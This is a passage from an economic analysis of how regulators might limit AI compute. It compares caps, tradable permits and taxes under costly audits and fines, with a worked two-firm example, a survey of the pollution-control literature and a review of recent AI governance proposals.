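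Malik also warns that in a small market, one firm's violations affect everyone else. Suppose the audit probability is 0.25, but A believes it is 0.20 and pays at most 4 for a permit. B obeys the law and uses 4 units. If the regulator catches A and A corrects its estimate, the price rises to 5, and B sells another permit and uses only 3 units. Compute permits would probably have only a few large buyers, which may also be able to influence the price deliberately.

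All of this assumes a constant fine per unit. Keeler also considers a fine per unit that rises with the size of the violation, in which case permits can lead more firms to violate. In the previous section's schedule, the fine starts at 20 per unit and rises by 10 with each unit of excess. With an audit probability of 0.20 and caps of 5, A exceeds its cap by one unit and B complies, so total use is 11. With permits, the permit price is about 4.67 and each firm exceeds its permits by a third of a unit. Total use is slightly lower, at 10.67, but both firms break the law. Keeler shows that total use can also be higher with permits than with caps, for instance if the fine per unit rises slowly at first and steeply later.

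A legal maximum on the total fine is a more serious problem, since a firm that expects to pay the maximum anyway has no reason to keep any permits. Suppose the maximum is 60. If A obeys, it uses 7 units worth 59.5 and pays 10 for two permits, for a net gain of 49.5. If it cheats, it can sell all five of its permits for 25 and use 12 units worth 72, for a total of 97 minus the expected fine. Cheating therefore gains A 47.5 before the fine, and the regulator needs an audit probability of 47.5/60, or about 0.79, to deter it. With a cap of 5 and the same maximum, 0.41 was enough, because A could not sell its cap. A probability of 0.46 would be enough for B, so the two firms no longer need the same audit rate.

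The regulator has some protection against this. It can see in the registry that A has sold all its permits. If A still runs large data centers, A is an obvious firm to audit. The law can also require A to hand over the missing permits in the next period, on top of the fine. If permits still cost 5 at that point, this rule lowers the required probability from 0.79 to about 0.41. A permit system with a maximum fine therefore needs this rule much more than a system of caps does.

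### Weak limits and taxes

With an audit probability of 0.20, each unit of compute costs a firm 4, either as the price of a permit or as an expected fine. A tax of 4 per unit would also lead A to use 8 units and B to use 4. A weakly enforced limit thus works like a tax, except that the firms break the law and the government collects only fines from the firms it catches and any revenue from auctioning permits.

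An actual tax would need audits too, because firms could underreport their compute. Malik points out that his model of a permit market becomes a model of tax evasion if one replaces the permit price with the tax rate and the firm's permits with the use it reports. A tax of 5 would reduce total use to 10 units. But with a fine of 20 for each hidden unit, firms would report honestly only if the audit probability were at least 0.25, the same as with permits.

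A tax and a limit work differently when the regulator is wrong about what compute is worth. Suppose it sets either a tax of 5 or a limit of 10, and every unit then turns out to be worth 2 more or 2 less to both firms than the regulator expected.

| Instrument | Total use if compute is worth 2 less | Total use if compute is worth 2 more |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Permits with full compliance | 10 | 10 |
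| Permits with an expected fine of 5 | 10 | 14 |

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a tax is better than a limit. Let c be how fast the marginal value of compute falls as total use rises, h how fast the harm from each additional unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error. If both curves are straight lines and the regulator sets each instrument as well as it can in advance, then

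advantage of the tax = σ²(c − h)/(2c²)

In the example, c is 0.5 and σ² is 4. If every unit does the same harm, h is 0 and the tax is better by 4. If h is 1, the limit is better by 4. A limit is therefore better if compute becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain amount.

Weitzman assumed that firms obey, but Juan-Pablo Montero dropped this assumption in *Prices versus Quantities with Incomplete Enforcement* (2002). He found that taxes and tradable quotas work equally well if the regulator knows the costs and benefits, but that uncertainty about them favors quotas more than it would with full enforcement. The last row of the table suggests why. If compute turns out to be more valuable than expected, some firms cheat instead of paying a very high permit price, so a weakly enforced limit has some of the flexibility of a tax. This flexibility is an advantage if the harm rises gradually,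 but a regulator that chose the limit because 14 units might be catastrophic would see it as a failure.

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes combining both instruments. He isn't sure that governments should slow AI down, but if they decide to, he would have them restrict the compute that each company spends on research and development. His plan has three parts:

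- A hard cap on each company's total research compute per year.
- A tax on research compute below the cap, with a rate that rises as a company uses more. Small users would pay nothing.
- A separate cap on the compute for any single training run, so that a company could not put its whole research budget into one enormous model.

Calero intends the cap for catastrophic risks that may appear suddenly and the tax for harms that grow more gradually and give society time to adapt. The tax also lets the most valuable work continue, but it will slow companies less as they become willing to pay more for compute. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely.

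He considers tradable permits less attractive, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while a unit of compute in frontier research may be much more dangerous than one at a startup. In the running example, this would be an objection to B selling two permits to A. He also admits that the companies willing to pay most for compute may be the riskiest, which is an argument against relying on a tax as well.

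The cap in Calero's plan would need stricter enforcement than the tax. Suppose the regulator combines a tax of 5 with a cap of 7 for each firm, and compute then turns out to be worth 2 more than expected. With the tax alone, A would use 9 units. To hold A to 7, the regulator needs an audit probability of 0.35, because another unit is now worth 7 to A. A probability of 0.25 is enough to keep tax returns honest. An audit rate chosen in advance is most likely to be too low when compute is unexpectedly valuable, which is also when the cap matters most. Without a permit market, the regulator could not learn of the increase in value from permit prices.

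Taxes have some practical advantages. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax authorities already have procedures for filing, auditing and collection, and that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority. But they expect it to be difficult to separate AI from other computing. Calero's tax and cap have a similar problem, because AI companies could avoid both by labeling research as inference.

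### Tradable allowances for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit market for AI compute. It would cover inference for customers but not training, because they fear that limiting all compute would hold back research. They aim to reduce energy use and give small companies a better chance, rather than to protect against dangerous models.

A company would receive free allowances, measured in units of power, according to the formula

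allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor lets the regulator favor or penalize particular companies. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances or save them for later years. Allowances grow with output, so this system does not fix the total amount of compute. If a company doubled its inference, it would eventually receive about twice as many allowances.

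Bornstein and Bedi then model a single company that chooses how many operations x to perform. More operations reduce its model's errors, which they represent as x^(−k), where k is a positive constant. Each operation also costs an amount a. Without regulation, the company maximizes −x^(−k) − ax. Their first theorem gives the result:

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With tradable allowances, the company has permission for F operations and can buy or sell permissions at a price b. Each operation now costs it a + b, because it either has to buy a permission or gives up the chance to sell one. According to the second theorem, the company therefore chooses

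x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

and sells F − x* permissions, or buys them if this number is negative. Since b is positive, x* is always lower than without regulation. For example, if k = 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company reduces its use from 10 operations to about 7.1.

Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company can be better off under their system if it receives enough permits. In their example, a company with permits for 10 operations would gain because it could sell 2.9 of them. But their model takes the price as given, and nothing ensures that anyone wants to buy. If all companies were identical and each had permits for 10 operations, they would all want to sell, and the price would fall to zero. If the regulator gave each company permits for 8, the price would settle at about 0.0056, no company would trade, and all would be slightly worse off than without regulation. When companies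 differ, some can still gain if they receive enough permits. If B received 6 of the 10 permits in the running example, it would sell 3 for 15 and use 3 units worth 19.5, for a total of 34.5, compared with 32 without regulation.

The model has no audits or fines either. Bornstein and Bedi write that violators should face harsh penalties, but in their equations a company cannot use more than its allowances permit. If it could, the expected fine would limit how much it would pay for an allowance. With an expected fine of 0.005 per operation, the company in the example would perform about 8.2 operations instead of 7.1.

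To enforce the system, a regulator would have to know how many operations each company performs, how much power those operations use, and which of them serve customers. Companies would have a reason to label inference as training or research, which is the opposite of their incentive under Calero's plan.

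## Which instrument costs less once audits are paid for

In the running example, a permit market gives the two firms 4 more in value than equal caps do. This advantage would disappear if the market cost the regulator more than 4 extra to audit. A fair comparison therefore uses net value:

net value = value of compute to the firms − expected number of audits × cost of an audit

Fines do not appear in the formula because no firm pays them when all comply. Full compliance also means total use is 10 units under either instrument.

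### A regulator that knows both firms

Suppose an audit costs 10 at either firm. To enforce caps of 5 each, the regulator audits A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.15, an average of 0.50 audits per period. These audits cost 5 on average, so the net value is 75 − 5 = 70. With permits, the regulator audits each firm with probability 0.25. The average is again 0.50 audits, and the net value is 79 − 5 = 74.

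Moving one unit of compute from B to A makes an additional unit worth 1 less to A and 1 more to B. The regulator can then audit A less, but it must audit B more by the same amount. Any division of the 10 units therefore needs 0.50 audits, provided that neither firm gets more than it wants. Audits cost the same under permits and caps, so permits remain better by 4, or equal if the caps are 7 and 3.

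This changes if the marginal values fall at different rates. Suppose an extra unit is worth 11 − 2q to B instead of 8 − q. Permits still end up with A holding 7 and B holding 3, at a price of 5. But with a cap of 5, B would value another unit at only 1, so an audit probability of 0.05 is enough to keep B within the cap. Equal caps then need 0.40 audits, while permits need 0.50. The firms get 77.5 from equal caps and 83.5 from permits, so equal caps have the higher net value if an audit costs more than 60.

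According to Chávez, Villena and Stranlund (2009), in *The choice of policy instruments to control pollution under costly enforcement*, Malik showed in 1992 that pollution permits can cost more in total than fixed limits, because they may cost more to enforce. Whether they do depends on how each firm's costs change as it pollutes less. Malik assumed that the regulator knows exactly what it costs each firm to cut its emissions and audits just enough for full compliance. With compute, the corresponding cost is the value a firm loses by going without it.

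Hahn and Axtell published another comparison in 1995, but it leaves out the cost of audits. They took enforcement as fixed, allowed firms to violate their limits, and counted the firms' costs and fines. Chávez and colleagues describe Hahn and Axtell's results as inconclusive.

### A regulator that cannot tell the firms apart

If the regulator does not know which firm is A, it has to audit each capped firm at a rate of 0.35, for a total of 0.70 audits per period. Permits still need only 0.50. If each audit costs 10, the net value is 68 with equal caps and 74 with permits. Permits now lead by 4 plus 0.20 times the cost of an audit, so their advantage grows as audits become more expensive.

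Chávez and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, the regulator knows that some firms have high costs and others low costs, but not which. To ensure that every firm complies, it must audit all of them as often as it would need to audit the firm most tempted to cheat. They conclude that under these conditions fixed limits can never cost less than a competitive permit market, whether one counts only the cost of audits or includes the firms' own costs.

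In the example, A would use 7 units and B would use 3 at a permit price of 5, which adds up to the limit of 10. If the caps also add up to 10, they cannot both be larger than these amounts, so at least one firm must value another unit at 5 or more. A regulator that audits both firms at the rate that firm requires must therefore audit each at a rate of at least 0.25. This matches the rate under permits only if the caps are 7 for A and 3 for B.

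The model assumes that firms are risk-neutral, that audits are always accurate and cost the same everywhere, and that the fine has no legal maximum. It also assumes that the regulator can set different limits for high-cost and low-cost firms and that each firm gets the limit meant for it, even though the regulator cannot tell them apart when it decides whom to audit. This last assumption is awkward and favors fixed limits, because a regulator that really could not tell A from B would sometimes give the caps of 7 and 3 to the wrong firms.

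When the regulator cannot tell which firms are like A, the number of audits that permits save depends on the mix of firms. Suppose one firm like A and nine like B share a limit of 50 units. With a cap of 5 units each, the regulator has to audit every firm with probability 0.35, or 3.5 audits per period in total. With permits, the price settles at 3.4 and an audit probability of 0.17 is enough, so the total falls to 1.7. If instead nine firms are like A and one is like B, permits reduce the total only from 3.5 to 3.3. Permits would therefore save the most audits in an industry with one leader and many smaller followers, as long as the leader cannot influence the price.

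### Caps that allow for the cost of an audit

So far an audit has cost the same at both firms. Caffera and Chávez (2011), in *The Cost-Effective Choice of Policy Instruments to Cap Aggregate Emissions*, let this cost vary. An audit may cost more, for example, if a polluter is far from the agency's office or has many separate points of discharge. An AI company that rents chips in a dozen countries would likewise cost more to audit than one with a single large site.

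In an extreme case, an audit costs 40 at A and nothing at B. With permits, the regulator audits A with probability 0.25 and spends 10, so the net value is 79 − 10 = 69. If it instead sets caps of 8 for A and 2 for B, the firms get slightly less value, 64 + 14 = 78. But with 8 units, A values another one at only 4, so an audit probability of 0.20 is enough to hold it to its cap. B is more tempted than before and needs an audit probability of 0.30, but its audits are free. The regulator therefore spends 8, and the net value is 70, compared with 69 under permits.

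The best caps follow from weighing what one more unit does. Let v be a firm's marginal value at its cap, v′ the slope of that marginal value, m the cost of auditing the firm and φ the fine per excess unit. Full compliance requires an audit probability of v/φ, so the regulator expects to spend mv/φ on that firm. If it raises the cap by one small unit, two things happen:

1. The firm gains v.
2. The audit bill changes by mv′/φ. Because v′ is negative, this is a saving.

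The combined benefit is v − mv′/φ. If it were larger for one firm than for the other, the regulator could increase net value by moving compute to that firm. At the best caps, the benefit must equal some common level λ for every firm:

v = λ + (m/φ)v′

In the example, v′ is −1 for both firms, so the rule gives v = λ − 40/20 = λ − 2 for A and v = λ for B. The caps add up to 10 when λ is 6. Another unit is then worth 4 to A and 6 to B, and the caps are 8 for A and 2 for B.

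The rule also covers the earlier case in which audits cost the same at both firms but B's marginal value falls twice as fast. If an audit costs 60, the best caps are 6 for A and 4 for B. These caps yield a net value of 55, compared with 53.5 under either equal caps or permits.

Chávez and colleagues derived this rule for pollution. Caffera and Chávez used it to show that well-designed fixed limits usually cost less than permits if the regulator knows each firm's costs. They report that permits can cost as little if audits cost the same at every firm and the fine per unit is constant. Under the rule, the marginal values must also fall at the same rate for this to hold.

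A journal reviewer noticed that this finding seemed to contradict the 2009 paper, which Chávez had also co-written. The two authors replied that the results differ because the regulator knows the firms' costs in the main part of the newer paper but not in the 2009 result.

Applied to AI, the rule gives extra compute to the firm that is hardest to inspect. If an audit at A cost 120, the best caps would be 10 for A and 0 for B. Firms would also have a reason to become hard to inspect, for example by spreading their work over many small data centers. The rule counts only value and audit costs, and a regulator worried about hidden training runs would probably prefer to give the extra compute to the firm that is easiest to inspect.

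In theory, more expensive audits can justify stricter limits rather than looser ones. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, models firms that report private information to a regulator, which audits some of the reports. The more freedom firms have to act differently from one another, the more the regulator must spend to deter false reports, so more expensive audits call for stricter regulation. The model is not about compute, but a looser compute cap could have a similar effect. It makes a firm less eager to exceed the cap, but it could also make some lies more profitable, such as a false claim that a model is safe enough to run on all the compute the firm is allowed.

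### The chance of giving the caps to the wrong firms

Caps of 8 and 2 beat permits by only 1, and only if the regulator has identified the firms correctly. It can probably see whose data centers are expensive to audit, but it may misjudge how much each firm values compute. Asking the firms would not easily solve this, for reasons given in the next section.

Suppose the firm with the expensive data centers is really B. B receives the cap of 8, which is worth 32 to it, and A gets 2 units worth 22, for a total value of 54. The regulator also spends 8 on audits at the expensive site because it believes they are necessary, which leaves a net value of 46. (A now needs an audit probability of 0.50, but its audits are free.) With permits, the regulator would not have to know which firm was which. The price would still be 5, the audits at the expensive site would cost 10, and the net value would be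 69.

A regulator that chooses tailored caps thus gains 1 if it is right and loses 23 if it is wrong. If ε is the chance of a mistake, caps are better on average only if

70 − 24ε > 69, or ε < 1/24

The regulator has to be about 96% sure. It could hedge by making the larger cap slightly smaller, but this raises the acceptable chance of a mistake only from 4.2% to 4.3%. If it has no idea which firm is which, its best option is to give 6 units to the firm with the expensive site and 4 to the other, which yields 62 on average.

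The next table repeats the calculation for other audit costs. Audits of the other firm are still free.

| Cost of an audit at the expensive site | Best caps | Net value of caps if correct | Net value of caps if mistaken | Net value of permits | Largest acceptable chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 and 2.9 | 78.01 | 61.21 | 78 | 1 in 1,680 |
| 20 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 74.25 | 54.25 | 74 | 1 in 80 |
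| 40 | 8 and 2 | 70 | 46 | 69 | 1 in 24 |
| 80 | 9 and 1 | 63 | 31.5 | 59 | about 1 in 8 |

The gain from tailored caps is proportional to the square of the audit cost. If audits become ten times cheaper, the gain becomes a hundred times smaller, but the loss from a mistake remains large. Tailored caps are therefore worth considering only if audits cost a large share of what compute is worth. An audit cost of 40 is already very high, at two-thirds of the value that A gets from 7 units.

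Real audits may be far cheaper than this. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that private auditors check whether exported AI chips have been diverted to other users. The think tank estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each, which is 0.005% of the chips' purchase price annually. Finding out how a firm has used its chips is harder than finding out where they are, but even at a hundred times the cost, audits would come to 0.5% of the purchase price a year.

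On those figures, audit costs hardly affect the choice between the instruments, and the comparison is essentially 79 against 75. The regulator might still have too few qualified inspectors. If it can carry out only 0.50 audits per period and cannot tell the firms apart, it can enforce permits but not equal caps, and total use under equal caps would rise to 12 units. Audits may also do harm that no agency pays for, such as interrupting work or leaking research secrets. If that harm is large at particular firms, the case for tailored caps is stronger.

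### Different permit prices for different firms

Chávez and colleagues point out that a permit market could also account for audit costs if firms paid different prices. In the example where audits cost 40 at A, the best prices would be 4 for A and 6 for B. The researchers leave open how to arrange this. If A could buy permits at 4, it would resell them to B.

One possible solution is to pay the firm with the expensive site a rebate of 2 for each permit it surrenders at the end of the period. The firm gets no rebate on permits it resells, so it cannot profit from the difference. The market price then rises to 6, but the firm's own cost is only 4 per unit, so the regulator can audit it at 0.20. If this firm is A, it uses 8 units and B uses 2. If it is B, B uses 4 and A uses 6. The net value is 70 in both cases.

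The rebate would therefore do as well as perfectly tailored caps, and the regulator would not need to know which firm is A. The regulator would still need to know the cost of audits and how quickly marginal values fall. Here that rate is the same for both firms, which makes the regulator's task easier. The rebate shares the main drawback of the tailored caps, because it rewards a firm for being difficult to inspect.

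### When full compliance is too expensive

All these figures are for a regulator that wants every firm to obey. The regulator might save money by setting a stricter cap than it wants and letting firms exceed it. Whether this works depends on how the fine changes with the size of the violation.

Suppose the fine per unit starts at 20 and climbs steadily by 10 with each unit of excess, and an audit of A costs 40. With a cap of 7, the regulator must audit A with a probability of 0.25 to hold it to 7 units, which costs 10 on average. If the regulator set the cap at 6 and audited with a probability of one-sixth, A would still use 7 units, because the seventh is worth 5 to it and adds 30/6 = 5 to its expected fine. Audits would then cost only 6.7 on average. But A would break the law in every period and pay about 4.2 in fines on average, and fines cost money to impose, especially if companies fight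 them in court. The stricter cap is cheaper overall if the government spends less than 80 cents to impose each dollar of fines.

Caffera and Chávez give the exact condition. Let γ be the rate at which the fine per unit climbs and β the cost of imposing one dollar of fines. Full compliance is the cheapest way to enforce fixed limits if and only if, for every firm,

mγ/φ ≤ βφ

In the example, the left side is 40 × 10/20 = 20 and the right side is 20β, so full compliance is cheapest only if β is at least 1. This is stricter than the 80 cents above because violations smaller than one unit can still save money.

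If the fine per unit is constant, γ is 0 and the condition always holds, so the regulator gains nothing by tolerating violations. It would do better still to charge a constant 30 for every excess unit. That would keep A within a cap of 7 with the same audit probability of one-sixth, and there would be no fines to collect. Stranlund had reached the same conclusion for permit markets in 2007. A constant fine is therefore a sensible choice under either instrument, as well as a convenient assumption.

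Caffera and Chávez then drop the assumption that the regulator knows each firm's costs. In this case they recommend permits, full compliance and a constant fine per unit tied to the permit price, like the multiple of the price in the previous section. A regulator that sets fixed limits can't use a comparable rule, because it has no permit price to tie the fine to.

*The regulatory choice of noncompliance in the lab* (Caffera and Chávez, 2016) tested whether a regulator can reach the same level of pollution with different combinations of permits and audits. The laboratory results suggest that firms may respond to enforcement quite differently from what the theory assumes. A regulator would therefore be wise to audit somewhat more often than the formulas require, which would add to the cost of both instruments.

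### A maximum fine can reverse the ranking

A legal maximum on the total fine also changes the comparison, because a firm can sell all its permits before it cheats. With the maximum of 60 from the previous section, the regulator must audit A with probability 0.79 to deter it under permits, but 0.41 under a cap of 5.

The table below assumes that an audit costs 10 at either firm and that the regulator audits both at the rate A requires because it can't tell them apart.

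| Rule on fines | Net value of equal caps | Net value of permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per unit, no maximum | 68 | 74 |
| 20 per unit, maximum of 60 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| The same maximum, but firms must also hand over missing permits later | – | 70.7 |

If the maximum fine is the only penalty, caps cost less than permits whenever an audit costs more than about 5.2. The regulator's ignorance does not give permits the advantage here, because Chávez and colleagues' result requires a fine that keeps growing with the violation. If firms must also hand over the missing permits later, permits cost less again. Deducting a firm's excess from its next cap would help the cap system too, although a firm left with almost no compute would be strongly tempted to cheat again.

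This matters for AI because laws usually set a maximum fine, such as the EU's 3% of turnover. If a government adopts permits without requiring firms to make up any shortfall, the system could cost more than equal caps, even though the government would know too little about the firms to tailor caps to each one.

Trading costs also reduce the advantage of permits over equal caps. If buyer and seller each spend 0.5 per permit on a sale, as in the previous section's example, A buys only 1.5 permits instead of 2. The value of compute falls from 79 to 78.75, and the firms spend 1.5 on trading. The advantage of permits before audit costs therefore falls from 4 to 2.25. The government also has to pay for the registry, which in a small industry could eliminate the remaining advantage.

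### Proposals and models for AI

No published model appears to compare caps with permits for AI compute when audits cost money. The results above come from pollution control, and the numbers only illustrate them. Several recent works address closely related questions.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training runs above a certain level of risk. A regulator would limit the total compute for such runs in each period and enforce the limit with random audits and escalating penalties. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same compute, according to a multiplier based on independent evaluations.

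Christoph wants the system to make compliance cheaper than evasion, but he does not calculate whether fixed caps would cost more or less to enforce. He also concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold.

His multiplier would affect how often the regulator has to audit. Suppose A needs two permits for each unit of compute and B needs one, and the regulator again issues 10 permits. The price settles at 4.4. A uses 3.2 units, which cost it 8.8 each, and B uses 3.6. If the fine is 20 for each missing permit, an audit probability of 0.22 is enough for both firms. But if the fine is 20 for each unit of compute without enough permits, the regulator has to audit A with probability 0.44. To keep the advantage of equal audit rates, the law should base the fine on missing permits. Firms would also have a new reason to mislead evaluators,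 and audits of compute use alone would not reveal the deception.

Permits can also cover the construction of computing capacity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries limit their total production of compute and robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them and could trade those permits freely, and the state would distribute the revenue to its citizens. The paper treats this as a mixture of a capital tax and a basic income, and says the payment would be relatively hard to evade because companies must buy permits before they build, especially if the state closely monitors the zones where building is allowed. This could make audits cheaper, but a limit on construction does not control how intensively companies use the chips they already have.

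Dean and Larsen propose something closer to firm-specific caps for the near term. Each company could spend only a limited share of its compute on research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They would use that year to prepare a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

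In their plan, an independent auditor verifies every company's regular disclosures. If the regulator pays for a full audit of every firm in every period, the audit bill is the same with caps as with permits. The choice then depends only on what the firms gain from trading and on whether the regulator wants them to trade. The same would be true of a compute market modeled on the EU's carbon market, where a verifier checks every report.

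*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives the most detailed formal model of how to allocate compute for safety. In it, a single regulated laboratory divides its compute among three uses, including frontier research and service to customers. The regulator wants to minimize danger while limiting how much customers lose and how late the research finishes. In the basic version, when the allowance for lost service is small, the laboratory should take extra compute for safety work from customers if the compute freed when frontier research finishes can serve them at once. Otherwise, it should also slow its research.

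*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models only one laboratory, which has nobody to trade with, and states that its results do not rank types of instruments. It does find that laboratories do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need to check how they divide their compute among the three uses, which is a practical obstacle for every type of instrument. The pollution models take the cost of an audit as given, but for compute it would depend partly on what records the law made companies keep.

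## How a regulator can learn what compute is worth to each firm

In the running example, the regulator can match the result of a permit market by setting caps of 7 and 3, but only if it knows which firm is A. It could try to learn this by asking the firms, under rules that give them no reason to lie. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. The regulator announces what firms may report and what will follow from each report, and the firms then report whatever serves them best.

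### Why asking is not enough

If the regulator simply asked each firm how much compute it needs, B would claim to be like A, because the larger free cap is worth 12 more to B. Hiding the purpose of the question would probably not help. In *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) expected polluters to exaggerate the cost of cutting pollution even if they did not know how the regulator would use their answers.

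The regulator could do better in many ways, including auctions, negotiations and several rounds of bids. The revelation principle, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI, narrows the options the regulator has to consider. If any set of rules leads to a certain outcome, the regulator can reach the same outcome by asking each firm directly for its private information, under rules that make honesty the firm's best choice.

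To see why, suppose A bids cleverly in a complicated auction and wins 7 units. The regulator could instead ask A what compute is worth to it and place the bids that a firm with those values would have placed. A has no reason to lie, because the regulator would then place bids that suit some other firm. The principle doesn't guarantee that a good set of rules exists. It also assumes that the regulator uses the reports as promised, which is a real difficulty.

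### Menus of caps and fees

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982), the regulator bases a monopolist's price and subsidy on the costs it reports. A compute regulator could similarly offer firms a menu of caps, with higher fees for larger caps. Each firm's choice would then serve as its report of what compute is worth to it.

Suppose the menu has caps of 7 and 3. The larger cap must cost at least 12 more than the smaller one, or B will choose the larger cap. It can cost at most 28 more, because the four extra units are worth 28 to A. With any difference between 12 and 28, each firm chooses the cap meant for it. The regulator needs to know roughly what compute is worth to each type of firm, but not which firm is which. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study monopoly regulation without assuming that the regulator has beliefs about how likely each type is, and look for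 a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances.

If the government wants to raise money from the caps, it has to leave A some profit so that A reports honestly. It can charge B up to 19.5 for 3 units, which is all they are worth to B. Those 3 units are worth 31.5 to A, so A could take the smaller cap, pay B's fee and keep 12. The larger cap of 7 units is worth 59.5 to A, so the government can charge A at most 47.5 for it. The 12 that A keeps is its information rent, the profit a firm makes from knowing something the regulator does not.

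The government could reduce this rent by making the smaller cap less attractive. With caps of 9 and 1, A's rent falls to 4 and total fees rise from 67 to 71, but the value of compute to the firms falls from 79 to 75. *Optimal Environmental Regulation Under Asymmetric Information* (Spulber 1988) finds a related conflict when a regulator doesn't know polluting firms' costs. In its model, the regulator can reach the result it would choose with full knowledge only if the gains from trade, minus the damage from pollution, exceed the firms' information rents. Otherwise, output and pollution are both lower than in that result. A compute regulator that doesn't care who ends up with the money can ignore the rent and keep the caps at 7 and 3.

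Without fees, both firms would choose the larger cap and the menu would be useless. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) removes payments from Baron and Myerson's problem and finds conditions under which the best rule is just a cap on the monopolist's price. A menu can also let total use exceed the aggregate limit. If the regulator is wrong and both firms are like A, both may choose the cap of 7, and total use will be 14.

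Singh and colleagues propose a menu for a different purpose, to keep AI providers that break the rules out of the market. A provider pays an entry fee and picks a license, which caps the price it may charge based on how its models perform in tests. A provider whose models fall short expects to lose money under every license, so it stays out. This works for all providers only if any random mixture of unacceptable models also counts as unacceptable. Otherwise a provider could pass by switching at random between two unacceptable models.

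### Charging each firm for what others lose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, keeps to the aggregate limit whatever the firms report. It has three steps:

1. Each firm reports what every unit of compute is worth to it.
2. The regulator divides the 10 units so that their total reported value is as high as possible.
3. Each firm pays the value that the other firms lose because of its presence.

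If both firms are honest, A receives 7 units and B receives 3. Without A, B would use 8 units, worth 32. With A, B's 3 units are worth 19.5, so A pays the difference of 12.5. Without B, A would use all 10 units, worth 70. With B, A's 7 units are worth 59.5, so B pays 10.5. After these payments, A is left with 47 and B with 9.

Suppose A exaggerates the value of each unit by 2. It then receives 8 units instead of 7, but its payment rises from 12.5 to 18. The eighth unit is worth 4.5 to A and costs 5.5. If A understates by 2 instead, it receives 6 units and gives up the seventh, which is worth 5.5 and would have cost 4.5. Either lie reduces A's net gain from 47 to 46. The same reasoning applies whatever B reports, so A doesn't need to guess whether B is honest.

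A simpler auction would charge both firms the price at which demand equals supply. If both bid honestly, that price is 5, so A pays 35 and B pays 15. But A can do better by bidding for less, because this lowers the price of every unit it buys. If B bids honestly, A's best choice is to buy only about 4.7 units at a price of 2.7.

| Rule | A receives | B receives | A pays | B pays | Value to both firms before payments |
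|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, both honest | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 | 79 |
| Uniform price, A bids for less | 4.7 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 73.6 |
| VCG | 7 | 3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 79 |

Unless the firms trade afterward, the uniform price does worse here than equal caps, which yield 75. The VCG payments avoid this, but legislators may find them hard to defend as fair, because B, the smaller firm, pays 3.5 per unit while A pays about 1.8. A pays less because B has no use for more than 8 units and so loses nothing from the first two that A takes.

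### Schemes from pollution control

The VCG calculation above takes the limit of 10 as given. Some economists have also used firms' reports to choose the limit. Evan Kwerel proposed the simplest such scheme in 1977. The regulator uses the reports to calculate how many permits to issue, and it promises to buy back unused permits at a price equal to the harm done by the last permitted unit.

Suppose the harm from one more unit equals half of total use. With full knowledge, the regulator would issue 10 permits, since the harm from one more unit and the permit price would then both be 5. If both firms overstate the value of each unit by 2, the regulator issues 12 permits and offers to pay 6 for each unused one, so nobody will sell a permit for less than 6. If both firms understate the value by 2, the regulator issues only 8 permits, and scarcity raises the price to 6. The price is lowest when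 the reports are accurate, so firms that have to buy their permits want to tell the truth, provided they expect others to do so.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that Kwerel's scheme needs a competitive permit market, and therefore many firms. The scheme also becomes very cumbersome if the harm depends on who pollutes, because each firm would then face a different price. Both are likely problems for compute, because there are few likely buyers and, as Calero points out, the danger depends on who uses it.

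Free permits also reward firms for overstating, a problem Montero describes in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008). If the firms in the example overstate by 2 and each receives 6 of the 12 permits for free, A uses all 6, while B uses 2 and sells the other 4 to the government for 24. Compared with honest reports and 5 free permits each, A gains 4.5 and B gains 8.5. Montero proves that firms would claim as much as the rules allow. An ordinary auction doesn't solve the problem, because firms may keep the auction price low and then sell permits to the government at the higher buyback price.

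Dasgupta and colleagues adapt the VCG payments into a tax. Each firm pays for the harm from its pollution and for the losses it imposes on other firms, minus an amount that does not depend on its own report. Reporting honestly is then each firm's best choice whatever the others do, even if there are few firms and the harm differs from firm to firm. But the scheme assumes that the regulator can observe pollution at no cost, and it doesn't balance the government's budget.

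Montero adds that this tax can fail when the total is fixed. In the example, each firm could report that it loses nothing as long as it has 5 units. Both would then pay nothing and use 5 units each, the same result as with equal caps. Neither could gain by changing its report alone.

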